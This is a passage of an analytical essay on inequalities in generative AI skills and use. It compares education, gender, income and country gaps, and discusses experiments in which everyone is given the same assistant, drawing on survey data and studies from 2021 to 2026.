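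The amount of checking people need to do also changes from one release to the next, and practice can teach a person how far to trust an assistant only if the assistant stays much the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. By GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it had risen to 59 percent, though Artificial Analysis had updated the test in between. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app in November with a faster model called Neon. Argon had appeared only seven weeks earlier.

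### Self-ratings, quizzes and tests

Researchers have measured skill with AI by asking people how skilled they are, quizzing them about AI, and giving them tasks. These methods can give very different results, and much of the best-known evidence isn't about assistants.

*The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,088 Dutch people in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It covered AI that selects news and entertainment, such as the recommendations in a streaming app. Respondents rated their own skills on six statements, for example whether they knew how to turn personalisation off, answered four true-or-false questions, and said how much they liked such systems. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, identified five groups.

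| Group | Share | Questions right, out of 4 | Self-rated skill, 1 to 5 | Attitude, 1 to 5 | Average age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average users | 44% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 49 |
| Expert advocates | 25% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 42 |
| Expert sceptics | 15% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 56 |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62 |
| Neutral unskilled | 7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 58 |

About one person in six therefore belonged to an unskilled group and gave themselves almost the lowest possible rating on every statement. People with low education had 3.4 times the odds of being unskilled sceptics rather than average users, compared with highly educated people of the same age, sex and privacy skills. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different sample in November 2021, they found both unskilled groups again, but not the average users or the expert advocates.

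The label "expert sceptics" is misleading, because these people strongly disliked the technology but didn't differ significantly from average users in knowledge or self-rated skill. Self-rated skill correlated slightly more strongly with liking AI (0.39) than with knowing about it (0.34), so it may partly reflect how much people enjoy AI.

An American study with a much larger sample has similar limits. For *Socioeconomic Disparities in AI Awareness* (*Information, Communication & Society*, 2026), communication researcher Sai Wang and two colleagues analysed Pew Research Center data on 10,087 adults. People with more education or income were more aware of AI, felt more familiar with it and used it more, according to Taylor & Francis' *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*. "Awareness" meant recognising where everyday products use AI, which is a kind of knowledge, and "familiarity" meant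 how much people felt they knew.

Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, point out that the data date from 2022. They also criticise the analysis because the question about use had no option for people who never used AI and the researchers treated ranked categories, such as income bands, as continuous numbers. They think the direction of the results may still be right. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), which probably describes the same survey, also links awareness to education and income.

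Feeling familiar with AI predicted awareness better than using it did. Sai Wang attributes this to people often using AI without knowing it, for instance when Netflix suggests a film. To illustrate the harm, she describes a job applicant who doesn't adapt a CV to AI screening because they don't know employers use it. Ben's problem is different, since he knows he is using an assistant.

Good general digital skills don't guarantee awareness of AI. In 2025, 84 percent of Dutch people had basic digital skills, the highest share in the EU, according to IO+'s *Netherlands ranks first in EU for digital proficiency* (2026). Yet the Netherlands had the lowest average awareness of AI in earlier international research cited by Taylor & Francis.

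Van Oosten and colleagues come closest to measuring what a person can do with an assistant. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they gave the DigIQ2.0 questionnaire to 2,417 Dutch people aged 10 to 94. It combines self-ratings, 31 knowledge questions and short practical tests. They reached 261 of them by post in neighbourhoods where many residents have little education or a migration background, and let them answer on paper. The sample therefore included people who are rarely or never online, whom the earlier laboratory tests had excluded.

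Respondents rated their skill with generative AI at 2.5 out of 5, the lowest of 11 digital skills. The quiz suggested that this modesty was justified:

- 64 percent knew that a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, the clue that sent Ana to the advice centre.
- 63 percent rejected the claim that its information is reliable because it searches many websites.
- 42 percent knew that someone else could get access to what they type into it.

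The last result matters for anyone who photographs a benefit decision, which may show a name, an address and an income.

In one practical test, people wrote a request to ChatGPT for a recipe with certain characteristics. Most managed it, but 52 percent of these requests were no more than what they might have typed into Google. Only 10 percent of respondents wrote a specific, detailed request or otherwise showed that they knew how to instruct a chatbot. About a fifth of young adults and of highly educated people did so, but hardly any children, older people or people with low education.

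Detail may not be the right thing to measure. Ford and Ford summarise research by Bassignana, Curry and Hovy (2025), who surveyed 1,000 British and American adults and collected 6,482 of their real requests to AI models. People of higher status wrote shorter and more abstract requests, which Ford and Ford take as a sign of greater command of the language that gets good answers. By the Dutch standard, a short request looks like a lack of skill. Both readings could be right, because some short requests include everything the assistant needs and others don't. A better test would score the answers people got. Asking for a recipe is also an easy task, since even a vague request gets a usable one.

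In another test, van Oosten and colleagues showed people four photos, three of them made by an AI image generator, and asked which were artificial. Among people with low education, 29 percent succeeded, compared with 42 percent of the middle group and 69 percent of the highly educated. Among people aged 19 to 25, 80 percent succeeded, compared with 25 percent of those aged 66 and over. If the task amounted to picking out the one real photo, the oldest group did no better than chance.

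These gaps are as large as those in the old internet tests, but the breakdown by education doesn't adjust for age. The low-education group may include schoolchildren, because the researchers classified people by the highest level they had completed. They have not yet checked whether the new practical tests give consistent results when the same person takes them twice. Spotting a fake photo is also a different skill from spotting a wrong deadline.

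The results don't support the hope that older people would gain most from a technology that is easy to operate. That may be because few older people had used an assistant by early 2025. A fairer test would give people of all ages some practice before comparing how well they judge an assistant's answers.

People's modesty about AI may not last either. The same respondents were cautious about AI but confident about the more familiar task of finding information online. They gave themselves 4.7 out of 5 for it, yet only 38 percent could say how to make Google show only Dutch sources. *The Netherlands fails the AI language test* (2026), from the Dutch IT company Conclusion, suggests that confidence about AI is already growing. More than two-thirds of the 1,000 people quizzed considered themselves at least basically proficient in AI, but the average score was 5.1 out of 10. Some of the questions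 were about terminology, though, and Ben can win his appeal without knowing what "LLM" stands for.

### What training would have to achieve

Many of the Danish workers who didn't plan to use ChatGPT said they needed training, and researchers recommend it too. Sai Wang's team suggests community workshops and lessons on spotting AI in everyday products. The Dutch team that found the five groups thinks teaching people to protect their privacy could also make them more competent with AI. But its evidence is a correlation between two sets of self-ratings, and a confident person would rate themselves highly on both. The studies of skill described here can show who might need a course, but none of them trained anyone, so they can't show whether a course would work.

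Teaching people to be more critical could backfire, because a critical user may also reject answers that are right. Suppose that 5 in 100 answers are wrong. Before a course, Ben catches 30 percent of the wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of the right ones. Afterwards, he is more suspicious and catches 60 percent of the wrong answers but rejects 20 percent of the right ones. Per 100 answers, he acts on 1.5 fewer wrong ones and loses about 14 more good ones. The course helps him only if acting on a wrong answer harms him at least nine or ten times as much as losing a good one. That may well be true for an appeal deadline, but not for a recipe. A useful course would therefore teach him which answers to check and where to check them, rather than a general distrust of AI.

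A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to receive a good assistant, a course, both or neither. Everyone would then do a realistic task, such as the benefit appeal, in which the assistant sometimes makes a mistake. The researchers would need to count both the right answers people reject and the wrong ones they accept, and report the results separately by education and age. If the course helped highly educated people most, it would raise the average but widen the gap between education levels.

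Such a trial would also need to follow people for longer than a few weeks, since a lesson about one model may not apply to its replacement. Van Oosten and colleagues plan six surveys in all and will question one group of people repeatedly. The surveys could show whether the Dutch become more skilled as they gain experience with assistants, and which groups improve fastest. They couldn't show what training adds unless some participants were randomly assigned to receive it.

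## Usage: how often, how intensively and for what

Usage, van Dijk's last kind of access, includes how often people use a technology and for what. Most surveys of AI only measure whether someone has used it, often within the past three months. A person who asked for one recipe and a programmer who hands work to an agent all day both count as users. The gap between two groups' shares of users can therefore close while one group still uses assistants far more often or for very different things.

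### Education gaps for AI and for the internet

In 2025 Eurostat asked people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months. In the latest version of the EU figures, 49.0 percent of people with high education had done so, compared with 25.7 percent of those with medium education and 22.3 percent of those with low education. Highly educated people were therefore 2.2 times as likely to have used AI as people with low education. People with medium education were barely ahead of those with low education, as in the Dutch laboratory tests of internet skills. Highly educated people had the highest rate of use in every EU country that Euronews (2026) analysed except Ireland, where people with low education did.

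New technologies usually reach educated people first, so the size of this gap means little without a comparison. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compared it with the internet's gap when about as many people were online as now use AI. For each country, Watanabe found the year when internet use was closest to the 2025 rate of generative AI use, and accepted the match only if the two rates were within 5 percentage points. In Greece, for example, 44.1 percent of people used AI in 2025, and 44.4 percent used the internet in 2010.

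| Country and matched internet year | Internet use, low and high education | AI use in 2025, low and high education | Gap in points, internet and AI | Ratio, internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece, 2010 | 16.1% and 75.9% | 18.9% and 66.4% | 59.8 and 47.5 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Portugal, 2007 | 23.9% and 89.5% | 14.6% and 63.4% | 65.6 and 48.8 | 3.7 and 4.3 |
| Czechia, 2005 | 25.7% and 72.7% | 47.2% and 55.8% | 47.0 and 8.6 | 2.8 and 1.2 |
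| Median of 16 countries | | | 56.4 and 28.6 | 3.9 and 2.8 |

Sixteen of the 35 countries had a matching year. The median gap in those 16 was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet, and the AI gap was smaller in every one except North Macedonia, where the two gaps were almost equal. By this measure, AI has spread more evenly across education levels than the internet did.

The comparison leaves out Germany, France, the Netherlands and nine other EU members where people took up the internet early. In the first year with complete data, more people in these countries were already online than used AI in 2025, so there was no year with a matching level of internet use. The result therefore doesn't cover the Netherlands, which supplied most of van Dijk's evidence.

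Eurostat classifies people by the highest level of education they have completed, so it counts a 17-year-old who is heading for university as having low education. This is probably why Czechs with low education used AI more than the Czech population as a whole (47.2 percent against 35.4), since many of them were still at school. Students were also heavy internet users in the matched years, so they affect both sides of the comparison. Watanabe repeated the analysis for people aged 25 to 54, which leaves out most students. The AI gap was still smaller than the internet gap in all 12 countries with a match, by a median of about 22 points.

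A harder problem is that more Europeans have degrees now than in the mid-2000s. Suppose that 70 percent of highly educated people and 30 percent of everyone else in a country were online in 2005. Overall internet use would have been 36 percent if 15 percent of the population was highly educated, and 42 percent if 30 percent was. With the higher share, the country's AI use might have matched a different year. When Watanabe adjusted the matching for this, the AI gap was only 11.5 points smaller than the internet gap, although just seven countries had a match and one of them, Ireland, was not among the original 16. The AI gap does seem to be smaller, but it may be more than half the size of the internet gap.

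The ratios are less reliable than the gaps. In Portugal the gap shrank but the ratio grew, so highly educated people had a larger relative lead in using AI than in using the internet. The ratio was smaller for AI in 13 of the 16 countries. However, five countries were matched to the first year of their internet data, and an earlier year might have fitted better. Without them the count is 9 of 11, and 11 fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5 percent of the time. Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is very small. In Romania only 1.7 percent of people with low education were online in 2006, which gives a ratio of 39.

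Watanabe didn't register the analysis plan in advance. Watanabe says that the private version history shows the plan only six minutes before the first draft of the results, and that Watanabe had already seen some of the figures and expected a smaller gap. Choosing the analysis after seeing the data can make a result look stronger than it is. But the plan's main rule is simple and the data are public, so other researchers can try different rules.

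Watanabe found no sign that later technologies spread more evenly simply because people are already used to computers. If they did, internet banking should have had a smaller education gap than the internet, but its gap was about the same in percentage points and larger as a ratio in 12 of 15 countries. Perhaps a free tool that takes requests in ordinary language is easier to start using, although a single comparison isn't enough to establish that.

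An American study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which Watanabe cites, gives less reason for hope. It compares technologies by years since launch and finds that early AI use varied with education in a very similar way to early use of the personal computer. The two studies answer different questions because AI took fewer years to reach a given share of the population.

Generative AI use is still spreading fast. In 2026, 54.8 percent of people in Spain had used it in the previous three months, up 16.9 points in a year, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026). The 2025 education gaps may therefore already be out of date. They also don't distinguish people who made one request in three months from people who make a hundred a day.

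### American men and women

In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked users how often they use chatbots and non-users why they don't. Its report *The gender gap in AI* (2026) shows that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, but men use them more often.

| Share of US adults | Men | Women | Ratio | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ever use chatbots, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 1.4 | 11 points |
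| Ever use chatbots, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 1.1 | 3 points |
| Use chatbots daily, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 1.4 | 7 points |

The ratio of men's to women's daily use in 2026 is about the same as the ratio for any use two years earlier. Among people who use chatbots, about 54 percent of men and 43 percent of women do so every day. Men also use a wider range of chatbots. Equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT (44 percent), but men are more likely to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Pew's figures for seven chatbots add up to an average of about 2.6 per male user and 2.2 per female user.

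Part of the narrowing since 2024 could come from a change in Pew's question. In 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. A man who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would probably have answered yes to the old question and no to the new one. If more men than women had done that, the new wording would shrink the gap even if no women took up AI. But the new wording is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the share of women who use chatbots rose by 19 points.

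The gap in daily use could be lasting or temporary. If women started later on average, more of them are still in their first months with an assistant, and their daily use might catch up as their overall use did. Pew would have to repeat the question to find out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically female names now account for most ChatGPT usage worldwide, though guessing gender from names is imprecise and the pattern varies a lot by country.

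Men use chatbots more than women do, and not only for work. Among employed adults, 40 percent of men and 35 percent of women use chatbots for tasks at work. More men than women also use them for fun or entertainment (28 percent against 22), while slightly more women use them for emotional support or advice (11 percent against 8). Van Dijk's usage gap therefore doesn't apply neatly to gender, because it would predict less entertainment use in the group that uses chatbots more for work.

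Other gaps in the same survey are much larger. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts chatbot use at 41 percent among lower-income adults, 49 percent among middle-income adults and 66 percent among upper-income adults. That is a 25-point gap between the top and bottom groups, compared with 3 points between men and women. Among Asian Americans, 70 percent use chatbots and roughly half do so daily, compared with about a quarter or less of Hispanic, Black and White Americans. Pew found that this difference remained after accounting for gender, age, income and education.

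### Seven times the reasoning on the same plan

A daily user might only ask about the weather, so frequency of use doesn't show how demanding people's requests are. To measure this, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. A model usually generates more of them for a harder question. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) reports that the typical power user (at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical user (the median).

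The difference comes partly from sending more messages and partly from sending harder ones. Power users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so if their total use was seven times as high, they must have sent roughly two and a half times as many messages. This is an approximation because the person at the 95th percentile for total use may not be at the 95th percentile for reasoning per message.

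OpenAI's figure covers only people on the $20 Plus plan, who all had the same reasoning models and tools. This makes it unusually relevant to van Dijk's theory, because differences in plan can't explain the gap between the median subscriber and the power user. Use also varies when an employer pays. Among people who had ChatGPT Enterprise, a plan for large organisations, and used it at least monthly, 19 percent had never used data analysis and 14 percent had never used reasoning.

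But the sevenfold difference is between individuals, and OpenAI doesn't say whether power users are richer or better educated than other subscribers. The difference may reflect what people need. For example, the median subscriber may be a nurse who needs an occasional translation, and the power user a programmer who needs help all day. Van Dijk's theory would predict that heavy users come mainly from advantaged groups, but testing that would require matching usage records to data on education, income and jobs.

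Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of value. An assistant may use thousands of them on a logic puzzle that someone sent for fun, and very few to tell a patient that two medicines are dangerous together. A clumsy request may use more tokens than a clear one. The count measures how much computing a person's requests use, which is somewhat related to their difficulty but not necessarily to their benefit.

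OpenAI's comparison of countries shows that intensity of use can mislead without information about who the users are. Singapore and the Netherlands were among the leaders in the share of people who use ChatGPT, but Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning. OpenAI suggests that because $20 a month is a larger part of income in a poorer country, the people who pay it there are probably unusually keen. A country with very few subscribers can therefore rank high on intensity, because casual users stay on the free plan.

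OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people read these numbers, because it sells subscriptions and the report presents the gap as a problem that governments can solve with OpenAI's education, training and other programmes. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and criticises the company for treating heavy use of reasoning as a sign of productivity. This doesn't make the sevenfold figure wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that the median subscriber is missing out, since some subscribers may already be getting what they want.

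### Doing more things over time

If light users gradually become heavy ones, a gap in intensity might mainly separate new users from experienced ones. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task. The data come from a random 0.1 percent of accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. An automatic classifier sorted the messages into 53 categories.

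The result for depth deserves more trust than the result for breadth. OpenAI calculated "depth" by comparing the messages people sent in the latest 28 days with those in their first 28 days, so it can go down if people lose interest. "Breadth" can only go up, because it counts every category a person has ever used. Someone who tries four kinds of task in the first month and one new kind in each of the next five months will reach nine, even if they never repeat any of them. Doubling the total in half a year is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

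The records ended on May 31, so only accounts opened before December 2025 could show a full six months of use. ChatGPT improved and gained new features during those months, including a better image generator in April. People may have broadened their use because they became more skilled, because there was more to try, or both. OpenAI also left out anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account. If the average also leaves out people who gave up later, it overstates how far a typical newcomer gets.

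Even so, the direction of the change is consistent with the idea that people find uses for an assistant by using it. For van Dijk's theory, it matters whether everyone's range of uses grows at the same rate. Suppose a group of graduates starts with six kinds of task and a group of school leavers with three. If both double their total in six months, the gap grows from three kinds of task to six, although the ratio stays at 2. OpenAI's published averages don't compare such groups.

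### Who uses AI for work and study

Most use of personal ChatGPT accounts is unrelated to work. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that the non-work share rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent in June 2025. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT* acknowledges that its data on individual accounts exclude company accounts, so such figures leave out a lot of professional use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, such as editing a text or writing code. Outside work, they mostly ask for information.

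Van Dijk's usage gap predicts that advantaged groups will use digital technology more for work and study, and other groups more for entertainment. Spain's national statistics institute (INE) asked people in 2025 what they used AI for and broke down the answers by education, which allows a partial test of this prediction for AI. People could give more than one purpose.

| Used generative AI in Spain, 2025 | Lower secondary education | Master's degree or similar | Ratio | Gap |
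| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For any purpose | 24.3% | 56.1% | 2.3 | 32 points |
| For private purposes | 17.8% | 45.0% | 2.5 | 27 points |
| For work | 4.9% | 39.3% | 8.0 | 34 points |
| For formal education | 13.5% | 18.6% | 1.4 | 5 points |

People with a master's degree were about twice as likely as those with lower secondary education to have used AI at all, but eight times as likely to have used it for work. Among people who used AI, 70 percent of those with a master's degree used it for work, compared with 20 percent of those with lower secondary education.

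The Spanish data support the other half of the prediction less well. People with less education did not use AI more for private purposes. Even among AI users, 80 percent of those with a master's degree used it for private purposes, compared with 73 percent of those with lower secondary education. Among the Dutch internet users, the less educated gamed and chatted more, but in Spain the highly educated were more likely to use AI for each purpose INE asked about. The survey doesn't separate entertainment from other private uses or show how much time people spent on each, so people with lower secondary education might still use AI mostly for fun.

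Jobs probably explain a large part of the gap in work use. In Spain, 33.7 percent of non-manual workers used AI for work, compared with 7.7 percent of manual workers. A roofer has fewer tasks for a chatbot than a lawyer does, however skilled the roofer is at using one. Age matters too, since many Spaniards with little education are retired. This is consistent with Van Dijk's model, which counts a person's job among the social positions that cause unequal access. But it limits what training can achieve, because a course in using assistants doesn't change the tasks a person's job involves.

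By 2026, the share of Spain's population using AI for private purposes had risen from 30.2 to 48.7 percent, and the share using it for work from 17.9 to 27.6 percent, according to INE's *TIC en los hogares 2026* (2026). Private use grew faster, by 61 percent against 54 percent for work. Growth in private use could therefore reduce the gap in whether people use AI at all while the gap in work use stays large.

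### Early adopters in rich and poor countries

Between countries, the usage gap seems to run in the opposite direction. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and Isaac Slaughter of the University of Washington analysed conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user. Their final data covered 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories who had each used the chatbot at least five times.

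A language model summarised what each person's conversations showed about them, then used that summary to sort each conversation into one of five purposes: schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. The categories come from research on how people divide their time. Some conversations were hard to classify. Two human reviewers agreed 70 percent of the time, and the model agreed with one of them 74 percent of the time.

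In two-thirds of the countries, schooling was the main purpose for most users. The share of such users was higher in poorer countries, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between that share and national income per person. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the poorer of any two countries always had the larger share.) The correlation was −0.38 for paid work and +0.69 for leisure, which was more common in richer countries. Use in poor countries therefore leaned more towards schooling and paid work, which van Dijk considers more valuable than leisure.

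Daepp and Slaughter offer three possible explanations. People in different countries may need different things from AI. Students may be the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poorer countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. Or people in rich countries may have used subscriptions to other assistants for their jobs and the free Copilot in their spare time.

Early adoption by students could produce this pattern even if van Dijk's model holds within every country. Suppose that in both a rich and a poor country, educated users spend 60 percent of their conversations on work and study, and less-educated users 30 percent. In the poor country only a small elite uses AI, so 90 percent of users are educated, compared with half in the rich country. Work and study then make up 57 percent of conversations in the poor country and 45 percent in the rich one, even though educated users in each country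 devote a larger share of their conversations to work and study than less-educated users do.

The languages people wrote in support the suspicion that users in poor countries were an unusual group. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the share of the population that knows English. Someone in Malawi or Bangladesh who chats comfortably in English has probably had more schooling than most people in their country. Users rarely wrote in languages in which models did badly on a benchmark, and almost never in African languages.

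Language could also affect what people use assistants for. In many countries, textbooks and exams are in English, but people use another language in daily life. If an assistant works well only in English, it will be more useful for homework than for anything people do in their own language. In that case, the high share of schooling would partly reflect how poorly assistants worked in other languages at the time. Models have since become much better in those languages, and OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. Repeating the study now would show whether leisure use has grown in those countries.

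The results count against assuming that people in poorer places will use AI mainly to pass the time. They don't refute van Dijk, because his theory mostly concerns groups within a society, while the study compares small samples of keen users from different societies.

### Is work worth more than leisure?

Van Dijk ranks work and study above entertainment because they do more for a person's position in society. Daepp and Slaughter similarly say that using AI for work, schooling or household tasks instead of leisure could lead to long-term economic differences. This seems reasonable as a prediction about who gets ahead, but less so as a judgement about any particular conversation.

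INE would record Ana's appeal against the refusal of her housing benefit as a private purpose, and OpenAI would record it as non-work. The worldwide study would probably class it as a household task, since that category covers personal finance and finding housing. These labels don't measure value, and the appeal could be the most valuable thing anyone in her street does with an assistant that year. If Ana otherwise uses the assistant to settle arguments about football, a count of her messages would make her look like someone who uses AI for fun.

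Researchers also classify uses differently. The worldwide study counts informal learning as leisure if nothing external depends on it, so a conversation with Copilot about the causes of the First World War is leisure for a retired bus driver but schooling for a pupil. In the Dutch internet surveys, independent learning belonged to personal development, one of the purposes that van Deursen and van Dijk rated most highly. The same activity could therefore count as evidence for or against the usage gap, depending on the study.

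Using an assistant for schoolwork doesn't always lead to learning either. The worldwide study counts any conversation that looks like an assignment as schooling, whether the student wanted an explanation or an answer to copy. Some of the Estonian students tried to get direct answers out of their Socratic chatbots. A pupil who hands in copied essays every week scores well on this measure of valuable use, but may learn less than a friend who uses the same assistant to invent stories. Similarly, when an employee uses AI to finish a report sooner, the benefit may go to the employer.

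Playful use might also prepare people for serious use. Someone who uses an assistant to plan an imaginary football league learns how to give it context and correct its mistakes, and may then try it on a job application. The internet research supports this only weakly, since the Dutch laboratory tests found no link between hours online and skill at finding and judging information. But an assistant responds to what a person writes, which may make it better for practice than a games website.

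A fairer measure would start from what people were trying to do. Researchers could ask a random sample of users what depended on the answer in a few of their recent conversations, whether it helped, and what they would have done without the assistant. They could then compare how often AI helped people with different levels of education to handle an important problem better. If less-educated people used assistants mostly for entertainment, this would be a real inequality if they had as many refused claims, confusing prescriptions and job applications as everyone else but took fewer of them to an assistant they already had. It would hardly be one if they used assistants this way because they had few serious problems to solve.

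## Experiments that give everyone the same assistant

Researchers can't tell from usage records whether light users have little need for an assistant or get little out of it. They can separate the two by giving everyone the same assistant and the same problem. Material access is then equal and everyone has a similar reason to use the tool, so differences in the results come mainly from people's skills and how they use it. If the researchers also give the problem to a randomly chosen group without an assistant, they can check whether AI widens or narrows the gap between more-educated and less-educated people.

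Such experiments skip part of van Dijk's sequence. Participants have volunteered and usually work on a task the researchers chose, so the results don't show who would have thought to ask an assistant at home.

### The same business problem, with and without AI

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In late 2025, the researchers recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. The lower-education group (520 people) had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any later degree, while the higher-education group (654 people) had completed more than half of one. Participants needed a personal computer and could earn about $18 in gift cards for good work.

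Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to write a reply that answered three questions about the problem and proposed a solution. 562 participants were randomly assigned to have a chat window with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and a short tutorial on using it. The rest had to work without AI.

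Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. Participants earned up to six content points for the diagnosis and four for the solution, but a solution that missed the root cause earned nothing. An AI model graded every reply ten times. AI grading could have favoured replies written by another AI model, but two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI. Their scores correlated above 0.9 with the model's.

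Cruces and colleagues report the scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Zero is the average score of the lower-education group without AI. The first two rows of the table below are their results. The last two combine the same averages to show what would have happened if only one group had had the assistant.

| Who has the assistant | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
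| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Everybody | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Only the higher-education group | 0 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Only the lower-education group | 1.24 | 0.55 | −0.69 |

The assistant helped both groups, but the lower-education group more. The gap between them fell from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations, so equal access closed about three-quarters of it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with higher education outscored about 71 percent of the lower-education group when no one had AI, and about 55 percent when everyone did.

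The third row gives a strong reason to care about material access. Giving the assistant only to the more educated people would have made the gap about ten times as large as it was with equal access. Less educated people with the assistant also did much better than more educated people without it.

Three-quarters is the best estimate in a wide range. The gap fell by 0.41 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.17 to 0.65). The remaining gap of 0.139 is not statistically significant (p = 0.110), but its confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.31, so the assistant may have removed the gap entirely or left more than half of it.

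One part of the score was whether participants found the root cause of the problem. Without AI, 50 percent of the lower-education group and 65 percent of the higher-education group found it. With AI, 84 and 88 percent did. The gap fell from 15 percentage points to 4, and the ratio from 1.3 to 1.05, so in this case the difference between the groups shrank by either measure.

The task helped produce these results. Cruces and colleagues tested it beforehand to make sure that less-educated people would find it difficult but possible. In unpublished British research that they cite, more-educated people did no better than less-educated people even without AI, so there was no education gap to close. Scores in the Cruces study were also capped at 10. With AI, about 21 percent of the higher-education group and 13 percent of the lower-education group scored at least 9.75, and a harder task might have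 let more of the better-educated people pull ahead.

### How the two groups used it

Nobody had to use the assistant, but 86 percent of the higher-education group and 81 percent of the lower-education group did. According to the chat logs, both groups used it about equally heavily. They sent almost three messages on average and asked for help with about 61 percent of the parts of the task. About two-thirds of the users in each group asked the assistant to write the reply.

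The better-educated users gave more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem, although they didn't write more overall. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to start with a very specific request. The less-educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's full text into their reply. Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain the remaining gap. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and better-educated people may also have been better at judging the finished reply.

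The researchers had loaded the report into the assistant, so participants didn't have to work out which facts to give it. They couldn't have made Ben's mistake of leaving his sister's savings out of the appeal letter. The experiment shows how far an assistant can even out participants' results when it already has the relevant facts.

### After the researchers took the assistant away

Right after the task, everyone had to explain the root cause to the boss in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions about the task, all without AI. The higher-education group scored 0.300 standard deviations above the lower-education group among people who had worked without the assistant, and 0.200 above it among people who had used the assistant or could have used it.

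The lower-education group kept some benefit after the task, with those who had been given the assistant scoring 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The higher-education group gained 0.071, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two gains could also be chance (p = 0.398), so there is no good evidence that the assistant narrowed the gap in what people could do alone. The questions were also about a case participants had just worked on, and good answers don't mean someone could diagnose a new one.

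Cruces and colleagues then divided the people with access by how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with and how long they spent on it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, quick and slower workers wrote almost equally good replies, scoring 1.97 and 1.88. But on the follow-up questions, the quick workers scored 0.07 and the slower ones 0.73. Many of the quick workers would have struggled to explain the emails they had written.

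People chose how long to spend, so the slower workers may have been more conscientious to begin with. The pattern remained, however, when the researchers accounted for education, age, gender and work experience. Quick delegation was no more common among the less educated. About 21 percent of them relied heavily on the assistant and spent little time, compared with 24 percent of the better educated.

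### Suggested replies in a customer support job

An assistant has also narrowed gaps in a real job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting. Access was random only in a small pilot, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that from a randomised trial.

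The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by about 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. In the 2023 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices, and people still quote those figures.

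The assistant's design probably explains much of the levelling. It followed each chat and suggested replies as the agent worked, so agents didn't have to decide when to ask for help or how to word a request. Its developers had trained it on the company's own support chats and marked which ones came from top performers, so a new agent could copy what an experienced colleague would have written. The system could withhold suggestions on topics where it had too little data, which left agents with fewer bad guesses to catch.

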